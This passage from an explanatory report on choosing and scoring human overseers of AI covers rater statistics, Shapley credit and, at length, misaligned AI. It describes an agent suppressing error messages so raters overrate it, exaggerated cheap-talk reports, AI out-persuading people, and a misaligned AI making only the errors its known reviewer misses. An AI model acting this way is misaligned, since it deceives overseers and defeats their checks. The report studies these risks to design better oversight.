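The weight is only 7% for six cases, so a rater with a perfect score gets an estimate of about 77%. It rises to 36% for 42 cases and 79% for 290. Riedl and Weidmann's two-trait model similarly pulls extreme scores towards the average. Pooling makes the estimates more realistic, but it doesn't change the ranking if everybody has judged the same number of cases. To improve the ranking, the organisation has to collect more answers or use other information about the raters, such as how often they look things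 up.

With a fixed budget, more answers per rater means fewer raters. The table assumes the same spread of accuracy, a budget of 600 answers to deferred cases, and an organisation that hires the top scorer.

| Raters tested | Cases each | Top scorer's expected advantage over an average rater |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 3.4 points |
| 20 | 30 | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 60 | 5.1 points |
| 6 | 100 | 4.8 points |
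| 2 | 300 | 2.5 points |

Requiring about 290 cases per person is the worst choice here, because the organisation can then test only two people. Testing 100 people on six cases each finds someone lucky more often than someone good. Testing anywhere from six to 20 people works about equally well, and the organisation could probably do better by dropping weak candidates partway through. The gain from choosing well is modest, though. If the AI defers 15% of cases, an overseer who is 5 percentage points more accurate on those cases raises joint accuracy by 0.75 points.

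The best split is different for measuring the contribution of a whole group, such as nurses or law students. Extra raters then help more than extra answers from the same people, so the only reason to ask anyone more than once is that recruiting costs money. If recruiting a rater costs as much as *c* answers, the best number of cases per rater is the square root of 75*c*, where 75 is the variance of a single answer divided by the variance between raters. When *c* is 12, that is 30 cases each.

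All of this assumes that the cases are interchangeable. Giving every rater the same 30 cases ensures that nobody gets an easier test, but the ranking may still depend on those particular cases. Agarwal and colleagues allowed for both problems in their margins of error by treating answers from the same person, or about the same statement, as related.

### Why scores expire

As the example of overseer B showed, a joint score no longer applies once a new AI model replaces the old one. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect by keeping their curve for people and replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, a leading model in mid-2026. On a sample of 5,000 statements, the AI's accuracy rose from 73.3% to 86.4%. The share of statements that the best rule gives to people fell from 45.5% to 13.9%, and people's joint contribution fell from 2.3 points to 0.4. People were no worse than before,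 but they were only slightly better than the AI on most of the statements they still received.

This calculation needed no new answers from people, which suggests a way to update scores when the AI changes. An organisation that keeps each overseer's unaided answer to each case can run the new AI on the old cases and recalculate every joint score. Answers that overseers gave after seeing the old AI's output are less useful, because they might have reacted differently to the new AI's output. If the organisation tested people only on cases the old AI deferred, it will also have no answers for cases that only the new AI defers.

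Old test cases can also be mislabeled. When Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the reference label, the label was wrong or ambiguous in 12. As AI improves, more of its apparent errors are errors in the labels. An overseer who "corrects" the AI on such a case earns credit for making the answer worse, so testing overseers of a strong AI requires much cleaner labels than testing overseers of a weak one.

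### Dividing credit when overseers overlap

When several people oversee the same AI, each person's contribution depends on who the others are. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the same point about an AI that advises a person. Its advice can be worth more or less to someone who already has information than it would be on its own.

Suppose an AI makes ten errors. Overseers C and D both catch the same six, and E catches two others, so the three together catch eight.

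| Overseer | Caught with no colleagues | Lost if this person leaves | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 14 | 2 | 8 |

Scoring each overseer without the others double-counts the six errors that C and D both catch. Scoring each by what the team would lose without them gives nobody credit for those six. The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory, adds the overseers to the AI in every possible order and averages how much the result improves when each one joins. C adds 6 when joining before D and 0 when joining after, so C's share is 3. The shares always add up to the team's total contribution.

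If a correction takes effect only when both C and D ask for it, their values in the first two columns swap. Neither catches anything without the other, and the team loses all six if either leaves. Their Shapley values are still 3 each.

Guo and colleagues use Shapley values to divide an AI's information value among the facts it takes in, and the same formula applies to overseers. Ten overseers form 1,024 possible teams, including the empty team. If the overseers judge separately, a computer can score every team from their recorded answers.

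Shapley values are better for dividing a bonus pool than for deciding whom to keep. In the table, E has the lowest value but is the only one whose departure would let more errors through. The organisation could let either C or D go without missing more errors, but it would have to recalculate the values before letting anyone else go, because the value of the one who stayed would then be six.

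## What if the AI or the overseers do not share the objective?

Every way of scoring an overseer so far assumes that the AI will use what it learns to get the result the organisation wants. Team theory assumes this too, which is why more information can never hurt a team that chooses its rules well. But an AI may pursue a different goal from its overseers, and overseers may disagree about what a good result is. In either case, the person who tells the AI the most may not be the best choice.

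### What an AI with other aims will report

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it, and the receiver can't check it. An AI's report on its own work is often close to cheap talk. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much such messages can convey when one side has the information and the other acts on it.

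Suppose an AI knows the quality of its plan, θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. An overseer decides what share of a budget to give the plan. The best share for the overseer is θ, but the AI's objective favours θ + *b*, and each side loses the square of the distance from its own ideal. If *b* is 0.05 and the overseer believes exact reports, the AI does best by adding 0.05 to each one, so the overseer has reason to stop believing them. Rough reports can survive, however:

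| Message | True quality | Overseer's response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Middle | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

For a plan of quality 0.47, the AI's ideal share is 0.52, halfway between 0.30 and 0.73, so the AI gains nothing by exaggerating. For a slightly worse plan, exaggerating would overshoot the AI's ideal share. The message "high" covers more than half the scale, so the AI's most favourable reports are its least precise.

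As interests diverge, fewer distinct messages are possible. In this example there can be up to seven when *b* is 0.01, three when it is 0.05 and two when it is 0.1. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the overseer learns nothing.

A biased source can sometimes reveal more when asked to compare options than when asked to rate them. In *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides, Wolitzky (2024) describes a seller with two products who only wants to make a sale. The seller can't credibly claim that both are good, but can credibly name the better one, because either sale is worth the same to the seller. In the example, this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer gains too. An overseer might likewise learn more by asking an AI which of its two plans is better than by asking for a score. Wolitzky doubts how robust this is, because even a slight preference for one product could determine what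 the seller says.

These models assume a strategic sender, and it is unclear how closely today's AI systems fit that assumption. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites the sycophancy and deception already seen in leading models as arguable evidence of strategic behaviour. It lists cheap talk among the theories that might help explain what such systems will reveal.

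### Raters who see only part of the work

An AI that predicts its overseers well can tell them what they need to know or what they want to hear. Training on human ratings can favour telling raters what they want to hear when they don't see everything the AI did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that installs software while raters see only a log. The agent can keep error messages out of the log by suppressing them.

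Suppose, with invented numbers, that an installation succeeds 60% of the time. Success is worth 10, a logged failure −10, a hidden failure −12, and not trying 0. If the log doesn't mention the installation, raters think there is a 25% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 75% chance that it never tried, so they value such a log at −3.

| Agent's behaviour | True average value | Average value to the raters |
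|---|---|---|
| Installs and reports errors | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Installs and hides errors | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Doesn't install | 0 | −3.0 |

Training on these ratings teaches the agent to hide its errors. Reporting them would score higher only if raters believed that more than 83% of silent logs hid a failure. Suspicion can also do harm. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, a successful installation normally leaves no message. Raters who suspect that the agent skipped the installation reward it for producing long logs that they would rather not read.

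Lang and colleagues proved that these are the only two ways to fail when the same events always produce the same log. If training on such ratings prefers a policy that is worse than the best one, that policy must do at least one of two things:

- *deceptive inflation*: it makes raters overestimate its results more, and so looks better than the best policy;
- *overjustification*: it makes raters underestimate its results less, but at a real cost.

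The theorem holds even with unlimited comparisons, so hiring more raters with the same view of the work would not solve the problem. Hiring raters with a higher β would not solve it either, since a rater can judge a misleading log with perfect consistency.

A developer can do better by telling the algorithm what raters believe when they see each log. In four small tests with a simulated rater, this led to the best policy three times, while standard training never found it. The method failed in the other test because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the developer cannot learn from comparisons how much people mind the suppression. The method also requires the developer to know each rater's beliefs, which vary. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the idea for people whose beliefs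 about the AI may be wrong.

A hiring test that shows candidates the whole record can therefore miss the skill that matters. A better test would include logs with something missing and check what candidates infer from the gap.

### Can an AI talk its overseers round?

An AI that can converse with its overseers may also change their minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. After the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, the AI was still 4.1 points ahead. In a separate test, AI raised more than three times as much extra money for a charity as professional fundraisers did.

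The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied.

Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline would not help an overseer who had already approved an action. However, the participants were members of the public discussing politics, without the records that an overseer could check. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the persuasion of human auditors as a risk but did not test it. If the result also holds for overseers, limiting how much an AI may write to them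 could protect them better than looking for people who resist persuasion.

### Delegating to an AI that may be misaligned

Several economists and philosophers have asked how to use an AI that may not share the user's goal. Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, assume that an AI adviser is truthful with a known probability α and could otherwise report anything. They prove that the rule with the best guaranteed result for the human always has a *trust region*, a range of reports that the human takes at face value. The human treats a more extreme report as if it were at the edge of that range.

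For example, suppose there is an even chance that a program contains a bug, and the AI knows whether it does. At worst, a misaligned AI always says the opposite of the truth. If α is 0.8, the AI's reports are then right 80% of the time, so the human should treat the AI's certainty as 80%. If α is 0.5, the reports are right only half the time and give the human no information about the bug.

A question with more possible answers is harder to sabotage. Suppose a bug is equally likely to be in any of ten files and the AI names one. With α = 0.3, the AI names the right file at least 30% of the time, compared with 10% for a guess. The alignment needed for the advice to be useful falls from 1/2 for a yes-or-no question to 1/10. So an overseer who doubts an AI may do better to ask where a fault is than whether there is one.

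Dworczak and Smolin also point out that the human in their model never does best by disclosing her private information to the AI. She can combine the AI's report with her own knowledge, and disclosure would only give a misaligned AI more to exploit. This is the opposite of choosing overseers for what they tell the AI. But the model assumes that she combines the two perfectly, and the radiologists who saw an AI's predictions did not. If people combine information badly, letting the AI do it offers a larger gain, which the organisation has to weigh against the risk that the AI is misaligned.

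*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) calculates this trade-off. In its example, a treatment helps 4/9 of patients (+1 each) and harms the rest (−1 each). The designer fixes how many patients to treat, and the AI chooses which ones. Suppose the AI must treat 4/9 of the patients and has information that can identify exactly who will benefit. An aligned AI treats only the patients the treatment helps, and a misaligned AI treats only those it harms. The designer gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 and the best case 3/8.

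| Information for the AI | Share treated | Best case | Worst case | Weighted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrestricted | 4/9 | +4/9 | −4/9 | −1/9 |
| Restricted | 1/6 | +1/6 | −1/18 | +1/36 |

The restricted information can show for certain that a patient will benefit, but it can never show that the chance of benefiting is below 1/3. A misaligned AI therefore cannot pick out only patients whom the treatment would harm. Without limits, information that helps an aligned AI helps a misaligned one equally. Fudenberg and Liang proved that such one-sided limits are best in general, and that the limit switches sides when the treatment is more likely to help than harm. They also found that a cautious designer should use the AI only for groups in which the treatment helps about half the patients, because the designer's own knowledge is least useful there.

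Knowledge about overseers can help or harm in the same way. An aligned AI that learns which errors its overseers tend to miss can check for those errors itself, while a misaligned one can hide its mistakes among them. This is an analogy with Fudenberg and Liang's model, not a result from it.

An AI can still be useful without being perfectly aligned. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) proved in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that handing over every possible decision requires near-perfect alignment. Handing over particular kinds of decision can be worthwhile even when the AI's goals differ considerably, just as people use financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay. A more capable AI may also face different decisions than a person would, so comparing the two on the same cases can be misleading. An organisation could apply this to overseers by letting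 the AI learn from them only about some kinds of case.

### Does a good fit make a weak check?

An overseer who works well with an AI may be easy for it to mislead. In Tong's warehouse example, the operator who reads the robot's requests as warnings does much better than the one who ignores them. But if she trusts the robot to warn her about every bad shelf, she must take its silence as a sign that a shelf is sound. A robot with a different goal could stay silent about a bad shelf, and the operator's skill at reading it would then make her more confident in a bad decision.

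Choosing overseers whose errors differ from the AI's has the opposite effect. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses standard upper and lower limits on how often two judges of the same claim are both wrong. The upper limit is the better judge's error rate. The lower limit is the product of their two error rates, unless each judge tends to be right where the other is wrong.

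Suppose an AI is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions and an organisation is choosing between two people to check its answers. Each person answers separately, and the organisation investigates whenever the person and the AI disagree.

| | Wrong alone | Correlation with the AI's errors | Both wrong | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker X | 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| Checker Y | 20% | 0 | 2.0% | 18.0% |

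Checker Y has the worse solo score but lets through fewer than half as many errors. Y also raises four times as many false alarms, so Y is the better choice only if missing an error is much worse than investigating a false alarm.

AI systems that judge other AI systems can make the same errors, which makes a panel of them less reliable than the same number of independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges was equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. A likely reason for the shared errors is that AI judges share much of their training, which *Agreement Overstates Evidence*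 (2026) gives as a reason not to treat them as independent. If so, adding a person to the panel may help more than adding a tenth AI judge, even one that scores better than the person.

There is less evidence about people, but their errors tended to differ from the AI's on the neuroscience summaries and the deception tasks. That independence can change, though. When the AI was wrong, the fact-checkers who saw its reasoning and verdict did much worse than those who worked without help. An organisation that selects checkers for their independence may lose that independence by showing them the AI's answer first.

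An overseer whose errors were independent of the AI's in the past may also miss the errors of an AI that can choose where to err. Suppose there are five equally common kinds of error, and each of five overseers misses a different kind, so each catches 80% of errors when the AI isn't choosing them. A misaligned AI that knows who will review its work can make only the errors that person misses. If the organisation picks the reviewer at random and the AI can't find out who it is, any error has an 80% chance of being caught. But if all five overseers miss the same kind, the AI can make only that kind and never be caught, even though the overseers' solo scores are the same as before.

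### Separate people for informing and checking

An organisation could get both benefits by using two groups: informants, who teach the AI, and checkers, who judge what it did. It would choose informants for their joint contribution and let the AI learn as much from them as possible. Checkers would need to make different errors from the AI and the informants. They would see the full record of what the AI did and judge it before seeing the AI's own account, and the organisation would not train the AI on their verdicts.

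No experiment has compared this arrangement with a single group of human overseers. The nearest evidence comes from *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which AI models fill the roles. A monitor model reads the complete record of an agent's actions and points out any deception, and a verifier model checks the monitor's claims against the record. A valid claim earns the monitor a reward and the agent a penalty. Li and colleagues proved that if the verifier is accurate enough and the penalties outweigh the gains from deception, the agent does not deceive in any equilibrium. In tests with small models, the method reduced deception even when the monitor was notably less capable than the agent.

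Li and colleagues train the agent on the monitor's findings, so it might learn what the monitor tends to miss. Keeping the checkers' verdicts out of training avoids this, but then the AI never learns from the errors they find. A compromise would be to train on some checkers' verdicts and hold back the others' for evaluation. UK AISI lists defining independence precisely as an unsolved problem for proposals in which AI systems monitor each other, and there is no precise definition for human overseers either.

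Consulting two sources can also deter each from lying. Wolitzky describes a case in which two advisers know the truth and both dislike some outcome. If the listener imposes that outcome whenever their reports disagree, neither adviser gains by lying while the other tells the truth. An organisation could, for instance, suspend a project whenever the AI's report and an informant's report conflict. But honesty is only one possible equilibrium, and the two advisers could coordinate on a false report.

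### When raters want different things

The methods for choosing a teacher for each question assume shared values, so they can mistake an unusual view for carelessness. Suppose a careful rater picks the option they prefer 95% of the time, but disagrees with the majority about which option is better on a quarter of the pairs. They will pick the majority's preferred option

0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 72.5%

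of the time. If all pairs have Δ = 1, an algorithm that assumes shared values will estimate β at about 1, although the rater's true β is about 2.9.

A careful rater who disagrees with the majority on some topics and a careless rater who shares all the majority's views could get the same total agreement score, so a recruiter who looks only at that score can't tell them apart. But if both answer reworded versions of the same questions, the careful rater will repeat their first answer about 90% of the time and the careless one only about 60%. The careful rater's disagreements would also be concentrated on certain topics.

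If the reference labels reflected the majority's view, such a rater would fall just short of a 75% cutoff like the one OpenAI's researchers used for the InstructGPT raters in 2022. If a fifth of the candidates resembled this rater, the cutoff could remove nearly all of that fifth. Training the remaining raters to follow one shared rule can have a similar effect.

Pooling everybody's answers causes a different problem when raters have different values. Suppose 70% of raters firmly prefer answer A and 30% firmly prefer answer B. An algorithm that assumes one set of values and β = 1 will infer that Δ is about 0.85, as if everybody mildly preferred A, when nobody does. We can infer the size of a gap from the rate of mistakes only if the answers that look like mistakes are mistakes.

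Lang and colleagues describe two approaches to this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) analysed what an algorithm learns when it lacks relevant information, such as who each rater is. Chidambaram and colleagues (2024) and Park and colleagues (2024) allowed for different types of rater that the algorithm can't observe directly. To identify these types, an algorithm generally needs several answers from each person. If each person answers only once, a 70–30 split could come from a divided population or from one in which everyone mildly prefers the same option.

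Selecting overseers for informativeness can exclude minorities or favour them, depending on the score. If an organisation measures joint contribution against labels that reflect the majority's preferences, every minority preference counts as an error. If it instead rewards raters for answers the AI could not have predicted, people with unusual views may score highest, because the AI can already predict what the majority will say. Careless raters are also hard to predict, so this score would need a check on whether raters give the same answers when asked again.

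Neither score produces a representative group, but the organisation can correct for this afterwards by weighting the answers, if it knows which group each rater belongs to. Suppose a minority makes up 20% of the people the AI serves, and the organisation recruits half its raters from that minority to learn their preferences well. It can then give each minority answer a weight of 0.4 and each majority answer a weight of 1.6, which restores the proportions of 20% and 80%. No measure of informativeness can determine whether those proportions are right, because that depends on whose preferences should count, for example when a decision affects the minority most. Weighting can't help if an agreement test has already excluded everyone in the minority.
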